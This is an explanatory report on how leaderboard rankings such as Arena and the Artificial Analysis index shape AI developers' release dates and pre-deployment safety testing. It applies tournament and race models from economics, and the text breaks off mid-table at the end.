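# How Ranking Incentives Affect AI Model Release Dates and Safety Testing

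## Model rankings, release decisions and safety testing

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies build the strongest ones, and new versions now come out every few weeks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in its launch note *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Outside organisations rank each new model against its rivals, often within days of its release.

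Part of what a developer gains from launching a model depends on how the model ranks against its rivals. This reward is a rank incentive, and a company can improve its model and still lose it if a rival improves more. Critics worry that companies competing for rank will release sooner, test less beforehand, or show the public only their most flattering versions and scores. Outsiders find this hard to check because they usually see the launch date and the published results but little of the work that came before.

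### From the end of training to launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lets outsiders follow most of one model's path to a release decision. A system card is a developer's own report on its model's safety tests.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In post-training, engineers tune the model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the company wants. They save snapshots, which are copies of the model at different moments. They also keep a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, so testers can see what the model can do without them. Tuning has no natural end, so a developer can stop a week early and accept a slightly weaker model. It can also begin safety tests on an early snapshot while tuning continues. Testing early saves time, but the tested model may differ from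 the one customers get. Anthropic states that the results in its card come from the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise.

Capability tests measure how well a model codes, reasons or does research, and they supply the numbers for the launch announcement. Safety tests check for ways the model could do harm. For Mythos Preview, these covered chemical and biological weapons, autonomous research, hacking, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Many of the tests are automated, so their speed depends on computing power. Others need people. Anthropic had experts probe the model's knowledge of biology, and it ran an "uplift" trial to measure how much better people did on virology protocols with the model's help. Extra computing power does little to speed up recruiting participants and marking their work, so a team in a hurry would save the most time by shrinking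 the human trials.

Outside groups also test models before launch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several of them, including government organisations, to check for risks such as hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites tests by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic uses these tests to support its view that the model adds little risk through automated AI research. A developer can save days by giving outside testers less time, and readers of the system card may never learn how long the testers had.

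Employees usually get a model before the public does. Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. That use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the model's system card was published on 7 April. Anthropic says it found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally. A company that shortens this period of staff use is therefore less likely to find problems that a one-day review can miss.

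Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a developer puts around a model to stop dangerous use. They need careful adjustment to block harmful requests without also blocking harmless ones. A developer can save time on this adjustment without testing less. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively so it could release the model both quickly and safely. It then reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

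Writing the card also takes time. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, and the day after publishing it Anthropic fixed two typos in model names, removed a quotation that came from a different model, and updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research. A developer short of time can publish a less detailed card, or publish it after the launch. Readers who compare cards over time may notice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he has reviewed so many cards he now concentrates on what is new.

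The last step is deciding whether to release the model, to whom and when. Most large developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before it can move to the next stage. Developers still have considerable discretion under these frameworks. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. The company notes that its framework did not require this. It also said the model had made "a striking leap" on many benchmarks, so high scores do not always lead to general release.

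### How the rankings work

The most prominent ranking based on user votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023. A visitor types a request, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the models' names appear. Only votes on anonymous answers count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

A plain table of win percentages would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that turns paired contests into positions on one scale. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, set out how it works. Each model has a hidden quality R, and the chance that model A beats model B is

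exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Nobody observes R directly. A computer searches for the set of values, one per model, that makes the recorded votes most probable.

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. This suits people, whose skill changes, but a released model mostly stays the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives this as the reason the group switched methods in December 2023. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena later began reweighting votes so that a model gains nothing from appearing more often, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains. It also began correcting for style, because voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. The style-corrected ranking has been the default view since May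 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a research paper that borrows Arena's method.

The published Arena score keeps the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A model with a 400-point lead gets about 91% of the votes against the weaker model, and one with a 100-point lead gets about 64%. *The Token Games* (2026) gives these figures and applies the same scale to puzzle contests between models.

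Gaps at the top are far smaller than that. In the last full week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology news site. On answers of similar style, a 26-point lead gives Carbon an expected 53.7% of the votes against Opus, or 1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)). Hays and colleagues report a similar result for the spring, when the first-placed model won 58% of its votes against the twentieth.

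Carbon led the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, by 7 points, equivalent to 51% of the votes. Distinguishing that share from an even split with 95% confidence would take roughly 9,500 direct votes between the two, but Carbon had 4,255 votes against all opponents together. The Bradley–Terry fit also uses indirect comparisons, which helps, but the order of the top two was still well within the margin of error.

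Arena deals with this by showing a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. It calculates the best rank a model could have by comparing the top of that model's margin of error with the bottom of every other model's, and does the reverse for the worst rank. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third in the same week with 1512 points, plus or minus 8, so its rank could be anywhere from first to about tenth.

Composite indices combine many tests into one number and involve no public vote. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine evaluations across four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm changes the tests from time to time, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 in August; Neon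 scored 61 in November and came third.

These indices are built from individual benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Developers often run the benchmarks themselves and publish the results at launch. The Mythos Preview card includes scores for SWE-bench Verified, in which the model must fix bugs in real software, and for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It also has a chapter on contamination, the risk that test questions appeared in a model's training data.

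The lists disagree, as the places of three recent models in November 2026 show.

| Model | Arena, text | Arena, web development | Arena, agents | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1st | 1st | top two |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | outside top ten | 7th | 7th | top two |

Some of the disagreement comes from combining different abilities into one score. When models have different strengths in different categories, a single Bradley–Terry score for each model may not reproduce their actual win rates, according to the appendix of *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026). The disagreement is attractive to developers because more lists mean more first places. Hays and colleagues include this in their theory by assuming that companies value the top spot within particular classes, such as models with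 downloadable weights or models below a certain price.

Models have also been ranked on safety since 1 December 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index measures how the finished model behaves, so a company could score well after very little pre-deployment testing, or badly after a great deal.

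### Who uses the rankings

Hays and colleagues name consumers, investors and technology companies among those who treat arena rankings as credible and economically relevant. Much of the published material is aimed at buyers. IT之家 prints each model's price next to its score, and Artificial Analysis reported that Neon cost $6.44 per task, compared with $7.76 for Carbon, which scored one point lower.

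Journalists use rank as a quick measure of how good a new model is. In *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, on the technology site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) opens the summary of the Neon launch with the model's third place in the Artificial Analysis index. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), a story on the Chinese trade site DoNews, is entirely about Google taking the top three places on Arena's text board. Google's sweep depended on a tie between Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder, which both scored 1512.

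Developers themselves make claims about rank. When Google announced Carbon, it called the model's cybersecurity and its work on long tasks "state of the art", meaning the best so far (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Anthropic said Fable 5 was state of the art on nearly every benchmark it had tested. Developers are also customers of the organizations that rank their models. Arena supports itself partly by selling evaluations to developers.

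This evidence shows that people pay attention to rankings, but not how much money a company gains or loses when its rank changes. A company would presumably move a launch date for the sake of a ranking only if money, or something it values as much, were at stake.

### Motives, outcomes and the evidence that separates them

A developer may want a high place on a leaderboard for the headlines and prestige. It may want more customers, revenue and investment than its rivals, which it would pursue even if nobody published rankings. Or it may want to be the first to show a new ability, a distinction it keeps even when better models follow.

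Delay can hurt a developer under any of these motives, because leads are short. Epoch AI, a research group with its own composite index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. If a rival's launch date is fixed, two extra weeks of testing would use up about a seventh of even that lead. Leaderboard rules can also put developers that delay at a disadvantage. Arena lists only models that the public can use or soon will, so it excludes models that developers withhold, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

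A developer can respond to ranking incentives by changing the release date, changing the depth of testing (how many tests it runs, for how long and with which outsiders), or practising selective submission. Selective submission means trying several versions, or running several tests, and publishing only the favourable results, for instance by entering private variants on Arena under code names. A developer can do one of these without the others. For example, it can bring a launch forward by applying broad safeguards without changing its tests, or pick its best-scoring variant without changing the release date.

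A release date alone reveals little about a company's motive, as the second week of November 2026 shows. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers a day later, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). The timing looks like a reply, and Google might have wanted, for commercial reasons, to stop customers from moving to Fable 5.2. But it had announced Carbon on 28 October, so the release was already planned. Leaderboard standing could also have played a part. According to 杨, Carbon went live on 29 October and took first place on Arena, which drops a model it scored before release unless the public gets access within two weeks. If Arena scored Carbon before release, Google had until about 12 November to give the public access. A wish to release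 first explains the date least well, because Anthropic's model was already out.

Coincidence is also a plausible explanation. Google had four launches in seven weeks, so up to 12 of the 49 days were within a day of a launch. A rival that chose its release date at random would have had about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those days, and Google has several rivals, so the chance of at least one match was higher.

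Internal company records would be better evidence of motive than release dates alone. If a launch plan written before a rival's announcement already named the same day, that would rule out a reaction. A plan changed the morning after the announcement would support one, and messages about the change might explain the reason. Without such records, researchers can look for situations in which different motives would lead to different behavior. A company that cares about its leaderboard place should respond when it falls from first to second by two points, even though customers would hardly notice the difference. A company that cares about revenue should respond when a rival cuts its price, even if the ranking stays the same. A company that wants to release first should hurry before a rival's expected launch and stop hurrying once the rival has launched.

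杨 reports that Google's Argon overtook Claude Opus 5.5 on Arena after coming out only four days later. Anthropic needed six weeks to get Mythos Preview from wide staff use to a published card, so nobody trains and tests a model in four days. At most, Google could have moved the release date of a model that was almost ready. Whether a shift like that reduces safety testing depends on what remained to be done in those last days. Finding out would require comparing the test plan from before the rival's launch with the tests the company actually ran.

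## What tournament theory predicts about effort and risk

Economists have studied rewards for rank since the early 1980s, mostly to explain how firms pay their staff. A vice-president who becomes president may see their salary triple in a day, even though their skills have barely changed. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) explains the raise as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard. In a rank-order tournament, the organiser fixes the prizes in advance and awards them by order of finish, so a narrow win earns the same prize as a wide one. If the contestants are AI developers and their output is a leaderboard score, the same theory predicts when they will work hardest. Later economic models cover which tasks they will neglect and when they will take risks.

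### Effort, luck and the prize gap

Lazear and Rosen start with two contestants, j and k. Each one's score is

q = μ + ε,

where μ is effort, measured in the points it adds on average, and ε is luck. For an AI developer, luck includes whether a training run goes well and which voters turn up. Effort costs C(μ), and each extra point costs more than the one before. The winner receives W1 and the loser W2.

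Contestant j wins if its lead in effort, μ_j − μ_k, is larger than the luck difference ε_k − ε_j. Let G(x) be the probability that the luck difference is below x. Then j can expect to earn

W2 + (W1 − W2) × G(μ_j − μ_k) − C(μ_j).

One more point of effort raises j's chance of winning by g(μ_j − μ_k), where g is the slope of G, or the density of the luck difference. Contestant j therefore adds effort until the next point costs as much as it brings in:

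C′(μ_j) = (W1 − W2) × g(μ_j − μ_k).

Contestant k solves the same problem. If both have the same costs, they choose the same effort, the difference between them is zero, and

C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) × g(0).

Each contestant increases effort until its marginal cost equals the prize gap times the density of the luck difference at zero, which measures how likely a near tie is. Raising both prizes by the same amount therefore doesn't change effort, though it can affect whether a contestant enters.

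Suppose, for illustration, that the prize gap is $100 million and the luck difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then g(0) is about 0.02, so an extra point raises the chance of winning by about two percentage points and is worth about $2 million. If μ points cost μ²/20 million dollars, the next point costs about μ/10 million dollars, so each developer stops at 20 points, having spent $20 million. Each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if neither had made any effort. Without that effort, each would have kept its $20 million, but customers would have had worse models.

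The less luck matters, the harder both work:

| Standard deviation of the luck difference | Value of one more point | Effort of each developer | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | $1.0 million | 10 points | $5 million |
| 20 points | $2.0 million | 20 points | $20 million |
| 16 points | $2.5 million | 25 points | $31 million |

This holds only up to a point. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives 40 points of effort, which would cost each developer $80 million for an even chance of a $100 million gain. Either developer would do better by not trying, so the two cannot settle on equal efforts. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests of this kind work only when chance plays a significant part. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983) analyzed the case with no luck. Contestants then choose their effort at random so that rivals can't predict it, and as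 more of them join, competition eliminates everything they could have gained.

The rule that more luck reduces effort is also only approximate. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two patterns of luck over the same range, one bunched in the middle and the other at the two ends. The second has three times the variance, but both produce the same effort in winner-take-all contests with two or three players. With four or more players, the second produces more effort. A leaderboard's margin of error is therefore an imperfect guide to how strongly the leaderboard motivates competitors.

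If one developer has a 40-point head start from earlier work and the standard deviation is still 20, an extra point is worth only $0.27 million, because the density at 40 is about a seventh of the density at zero. Each developer then puts in less than three points of effort. Both ease off because the leader will probably win anyway. Nalebuff and Stiglitz suggest handicaps, as in golf, to restore the incentive.

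Tournament theory predicts the most pressure among competitors who are nearly equal, as at the top of Arena, where only a few points separate the leading models. This pressure may also grow with time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models a competition in which followers catch up because investment has diminishing returns, making the top of the leaderboard more crowded.

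### Why judging by comparison can be efficient

A high score may mean only that the test was easy. Lazear and Rosen model this by adding the same random shock to every contestant's score. Subtracting one score from another removes the common shock but adds the rival's luck. Suppose the common shock has a standard deviation of 30 points and each contestant's own luck has one of 10. A single score then varies by about 32 points for reasons unrelated to effort, while the difference between two scores varies by about 14. Comparing contestants is more accurate than judging each score alone whenever the common shock varies more than individual luck does.

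A second advantage of relative performance evaluation, which judges people against others in the same conditions, is that its standard keeps up with a fast-moving field. A fixed pass mark goes out of date when chips or training methods improve. Nalebuff and Stiglitz stress that competitive pay adjusts by itself, because when a task becomes easier for everyone, everyone must do more to win the same prize.

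Neither advantage requires a ranking, though. Nalebuff and Stiglitz draw on a result that Bengt Holmström published in 1982, which says that a person's pay should depend on other people's results only to the extent that those results reveal something about shared conditions. Without shared conditions, comparison only adds noise. When there are many contestants, their average score can reveal how hard the test was, and a good scheme can combine that average with the person's own score. Such a scheme still counts how far ahead someone finished, which a ranking ignores. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also show that a contest usually works better if the winner must win by a clear margin, which lets the organiser keep incentives strong while exposing contestants to less risk.

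Lazear and Rosen's claim that tournaments can be efficient also depends on someone choosing the prizes well. In their model, an employer that sets too large a gap between prizes induces too much effort, and a competing employer can attract its workers with a smaller gap. Competition between employers leads to a gap at which the value of the last unit of effort equals its burden on the worker, the same result as paying for each unit of output.

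### Splitting days between tuning and testing

So far each contestant has had a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with an argument about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. More generally, in the paper's model, rewarding one task gives people a reason to neglect others that compete for their time.

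In Holmstrom and Milgrom's sharpest result, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and the job is worthless without care. The contractor finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care, and gains nothing personally from taking care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to take no care, so the client does best to pay a fixed fee. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that a contractor on a fixed fee is willing to divide that work as the client wishes.

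An AI developer does gain something from safety testing, because it suffers when its model fails in public. Suppose it has 30 days before launch to divide between tuning and testing. The dth day of tuning adds 3 − 0.1d points, so the first day helps most and the thirtieth adds nothing. Each point is worth p million dollars. The tth day of testing saves the developer m × (3 − 0.1t) million dollars in expected losses from later failures. The developer shifts days from one task to the other until the last day of each is worth the same, which gives

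days of testing = 30 × m / (m + p).

Let p be 2, the value of a point in the close contest above, and let m also be 2. The developer then tests for 15 days. If the prize gap doubles, p rises to 4 and testing falls to 10 days. If failures don't hurt the developer, m is zero and it does no testing, like the contractor who takes no care. If failures also cause outsiders three times the developer's losses, a developer that counted those losses too would have an m of 8 and test for 24 days.

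Any reward for the score, including one for absolute performance, takes days away from testing. A reward for rank also makes testing time depend on how close the rival's score is. When one developer leads by 40 points, p falls to 0.27 and both developers test for about 26 days. When the follower catches up, both cut testing to 15 days, although the leader's model is no safer than before. Testing should therefore be shortest when rivals have equal scores.

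The conflict weakens when one activity helps the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measured task when work on it makes the unmeasured one easier. Fixing a bug found in a safety test may also raise the model's score, and engineers can run automated tests while tuning continues. Developers are more likely to cut human trials, which add little to a coding score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. A separate safety team with its own pay and goals would stop the two tasks competing for the same staff hours, though the two teams would still share computing power and a launch date.

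*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* applies similar reasoning to AI developers. In its model, each developer divides a costly investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding, and each ability has a weight in the developer's win rate. A quality that voters cannot see would have a weight of zero, so developers would have no reason to invest in it unless it improved something that voters do see. In data from Arena, developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals. This fits the idea that investment follows the ranking, but catching up may be easier than pulling ahead, and the data do not cover safety testing.

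### Gambling from behind

A contestant can also change its chances by taking risks. Suppose a developer expects to finish 20 points behind its rival, and the score difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. To win, it must beat its expected result by two standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. If an untried training method raises the standard deviation to 40 points without improving the expected score, the developer wins about 31% of the time. It would even accept a method that also increased its expected deficit to 30 points, because it would still win about 23% of the time.

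If the reward were proportional to the score, a developer would have no such reason to gamble, because good and bad surprises would cancel out on average. When the prize for second place is fixed, a bad surprise doesn't reduce what the trailing developer receives. The favourite has the opposite incentive, because the same gamble cuts its chance of winning from 98% to 69%.

The risk-taking that tournaments encourage can be useful. Nalebuff and Stiglitz note that people are often too cautious for society's good, and that prizes such as patents can push researchers towards riskier methods that make discoveries much sooner. In tournament models, however, risk means the spread in a contestant's possible scores, and the contestant bears all of it. Trying a new training method that might fail is a risk of this kind. Releasing an AI model with unknown dangers also puts the public at risk, which the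 spread in scores does not capture.

Evenly matched contestants may gamble too. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, studied a contest in which two players first choose how much risk to take and then how hard to work. Both choose high risk and low effort. In the table above, if both developers move from a standard deviation of 20 points to one of 40, each still wins half the time but spends $5 million on effort instead of $20 million. However, a developer will reduce its effort in response to a rival's gamble only if it notices the gamble. AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so this effect is probably weaker among them.

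Players' beliefs about their own ability also affect how much risk they take. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) extends Hvide's contest to players who overrate their ability. Each thinks it is the favourite, and a favourite wants to limit the role of luck, so overconfident players can take less risk than rational ones. A developer that is behind but believes it is ahead might therefore take less risk than it would if it knew its position.

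### Sabotage and withheld help

Winning depends on the difference between two scores, so taking a point from a rival is worth as much as adding one to your own. In the example, either is worth $2 million. Nalebuff and Stiglitz note that contests reward destructive acts that hurt the rival more than the person who commits them, and that contestants have no reason to cooperate. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom's summary, Edward Lazear argued in 1989 that firms should pay workers more equally where cooperation matters. A smaller prize gap makes sabotage less profitable, but it weakens the incentive to work by just as much.

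For AI developers, the milder form seems more relevant. Suppose a company discovers a quick way to stop models from helping with cyberattacks. If it publishes the method, its rivals save a week of safety work, which they can spend on tuning. The company would lose nothing by publishing if it were rewarded for absolute results, but it may lose its place if it is rewarded for rank. A rank incentive also gives each developer a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' models and publicise them, which would hurt those rivals but could help customers.

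### How well the model fits AI developers

In the contest between AI developers, customers, investors and journalists create the prize gap through their separate decisions, and nobody adjusts it to match the value of better models. Lazear and Rosen's efficiency result therefore does not apply here. The rewards for rank could produce too much effort or too little.

The prizes are not fixed either. A headline about first place comes close to a pure prize for rank, but the rewards of commercial leadership also depend on price and on how much better a model is than its rivals. The theory is least suited to explaining the wish to be first, since Lazear and Rosen compare all contestants at one moment, while AI developers choose their own launch dates. Having many leaderboards also reduces the difference in reward between winning and losing on any one of them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence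 in LLM Leaderboards* uses the win rate as a simplified measure of competitive standing and does not assume that companies optimise for one public list.

Lazear and Rosen also study a single contest, while AI developers compete again every few weeks. Rosen's *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments* examines contests with several rounds, such as a career in which each promotion makes the next one possible. People near the top have fewer promotions left to win, so they put in less effort unless the last prizes are very large. AI developers have no foreseeable final round, which should keep even a leader working. Repeated competition affects testing in two opposite ways. Short leads make each win less valuable, which lowers p, but a company's reputation for carelessness carries over into later rounds, which raises m.

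A developer might also lose its place through a public safety failure. Let P be the chance of finishing first and r the chance of a failure that forfeits the position. The developer then keeps first place with probability P × (1 − r). Moving a day from tuning to testing lowers both P and r. This raises the chance of keeping first place only if the percentage increase in (1 − r) is larger than the percentage decrease in P. The size of the prize doesn't affect this condition, because a larger prize increases both the value of winning first place and the loss from forfeiting it.

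Suppose r is 10% and a day of tuning adds 1.5 points, with the standard deviation again at 20.

- A developer level with its rival gives up 3 percentage points of its 50% chance by skipping that day. A day of testing must cut r by more than about 5 percentage points to be worth it.
- A developer 40 points ahead gives up 0.4 points of a 98% chance, so a cut of less than half a point is enough.
- A developer 40 points behind also gives up 0.4 points, but its chance is only 2.3% to begin with. Testing would have to cut r by 16 points, which is impossible when r is only 10%.

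The prediction for followers therefore depends on the consequences of a failure. If a failure brings lawsuits and lost customers regardless of the company's rank, a distant follower should test for longer than a close one, because first place is out of reach anyway. If the only consequence is a lower rank, a distant follower has almost nothing to lose and should skip testing. Comparing how thoroughly leaders and followers test could help show which consequences matter more.

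### When rank incentives would increase testing

Rank incentives favour more testing when a developer has a secure lead that a failure would destroy, or when tests help to improve the model's score. They also favour it when important customers choose between similar models by the evidence for their safety, because those customers are then ranking the models partly on testing.

A public ranking of safety could have a similar effect, but only on what it measures. A developer competing for first place on Artificial Analysis's new safety index has a reason to test and improve how its model refuses harmful requests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument then applies within safety work. The developer may spend more time on refusals and less on slower studies, such as testing whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology.

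Such a ranking might also do more good by exposing the worst performer than by honouring the best. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that in a large field, a penalty for last place motivates people better than a prize for first. With ten equal contestants, someone who stops trying gives up only a one-in-ten chance of the top prize, but their chance of finishing last rises from one in ten to near certainty. For AI developers, the penalty might be bad publicity or the loss of cautious customers. It would encourage testing only if less testing led to a lower rank, which a ranking of finished models does not ensure.

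## What race models predict about release timing

Race models let each firm choose its own date or speed, whereas tournament theory treats the date of the contest as fixed. The simplest race model is the preemption game, in which each player decides when to act and gains by acting just before a rival. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed such a game in 1985 for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies their method to AI developers.

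### How a rival brings the release forward

In Qi's example, a model's quality after t years of development is

q = 1 − e^(−t).

Quality starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. Waiting has a cost, because profit loses about 10% of its value for each year of delay. A firm without rivals therefore earns

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)).

A lone firm should keep waiting as long as quality grows by more than 10% a year. The growth rate of quality is 1 / (e^t − 1), which falls to 0.1 when e^t = 11, so the firm releases at t = ln 11, or about 2.40 years. By then quality has reached 91%, and the discounted profit is 0.715.

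Now add a rival, and suppose that whoever releases first gets 60% of the market. Once the leader has launched, the follower cannot be first any more. It behaves like a lone firm, waits until 2.40 years and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. A leader that releases at time t earns 0.6 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). Leading and following pay the same when

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.286 / 0.6 = 0.477,

which happens at about t = 0.72. Before that date a firm would rather follow, and after it a firm would rather lead. If one firm plans to release at 1.50, the other does better by releasing at 1.49, which gives the first a reason to choose 1.48, and so on down to 0.72. The leader then launches a model with 51% quality.

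If both firms waited until 2.40 and split the market, each would earn 0.358 instead of 0.286. But either could then earn 0.429 by releasing just before the other, so an agreement to wait needs enforcement.

Even a small advantage for the first mover has a large effect:

| First mover's share of the market | Leader releases after | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 years | 91% |
| 55% | 1.05 years | 65% |
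| 60% | 0.72 years | 51% |
| 70% | 0.38 years | 32% |

Under preemption, the leader keeps its larger share permanently, even after the follower releases a much better model. That may be realistic where customers have built software around a model and switching would be expensive, but not on a leaderboard, where a better model takes first place as soon as it appears. Preemption is therefore a theory about being first, or locking in customers early, and explains little about the value of a high rank.

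### Standards and waiting periods

Qi also counts the harm that a poor model does to the public, which is (1 − q)² in the example. At the weight Qi gives to harm, the best release date for society is 2.64 years. A firm with no rival that ignores the harm releases at 2.40 years, only slightly too early, so competition causes most of the rush in this example. Charging firms for the harm they cause would only partly help, because they would still be racing a rival. When the first mover gets a 70% share, the charge delays release from 0.38 to 0.78 years.

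A minimum standard works better. Suppose no firm may release a model until its quality reaches 93%, which takes 2.64 years. Neither firm gains by waiting longer, so both release at that point, which is the best date. A laxer standard, requiring only the quality reached after 1.5 years, would delay the leader but move the follower's release up from 2.40 years to 1.5. By releasing then, the follower would get half the market immediately, which would be worth 0.334 to it, more than the 0.286 it could get by waiting. Total harm would still fall from about 0.25 to 0.10.

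Qi argues that a fixed waiting period can backfire if firms must submit a finished model and cannot change it before release. Drug approval works this way, since a company cannot reformulate a drug under review. Under such a rule, Qi argues, firms would race to submit, moving their submissions earlier by the full length of the wait and releasing a worse model on the same day as before. With a 60% share for the first mover and a wait of 0.36 years, they would submit after 0.36 years, when quality is only 30%.

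Qi's own equations do not lead to this result. The wait delays income for both the leader and the follower, so it multiplies both sides of the equation above by the same factor, which cancels. The leader still submits its model at 0.72 years, with quality unchanged at 51%, but releases it at 1.08 years. Firms would submit 0.36 years earlier only if they could keep improving the model during the wait, and then they would release the same model on the same day as without the rule.

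A freeze could still do harm in a way the race model leaves out, because a firm barred from changing its AI model cannot fix the flaws that reviewers find. It could also do good if outsiders used the time to prepare defences.

The case for a standard also relies on the assumption in Qi's model that a better AI system is always safer, which means every extra month of development reduces harm. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because its greater ability made it more dangerous. A developer may also use extra time before launch to raise its model's score. A standard would protect the public only if it measured safety directly, so that developers had to do safety work to meet it.

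Qi concludes that both firms release together at 0.72 years. But they would then split the market and earn 0.238 each, while either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40 years. Once the follower's choice is corrected, the model predicts that one firm releases early and the other much later, with equal profits, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's original analysis. Qi treats clusters of releases, such as four within six days in November 2025 by the paper's count, as confirmation of the model. But the corrected model predicts long gaps between launches, so the clusters need another explanation.

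### Close rivals and thin safety margins

Firms in Qi's model choose only a release date, whereas teams in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety.

A version with two teams shows the mechanism. Let s be the chance that a team's AI causes no disaster. A team's speed is its skill minus s, and the faster team wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the stronger team has a lead in skill of d, the weaker team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. That is worth about s − d to the weaker team, while letting the rival win is worth (1 − e) × s. The weaker team stops trying to overtake when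 the two are equal, which gives

s = d / e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's AI has a 40% chance of being safe. If enmity rises to 1, the chance falls to 20%. If the teams have equal skill, the chance is zero, however mild their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This is partly because adding teams shrinks the leader's advantage. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

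*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, a result its abstract describes as surprising. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut corners when they discover they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory likely, much as tournament theory predicts more effort when luck matters less.

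A leaderboard shows developers how their finished models compare with their rivals', and the models at the top are mostly close. But a developer deciding how long to test its next model needs to know what its rivals have in training, which a leaderboard shows only indirectly.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the race during a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The model tracks how fast labs develop AI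 over many releases, so it does not predict any single release date.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
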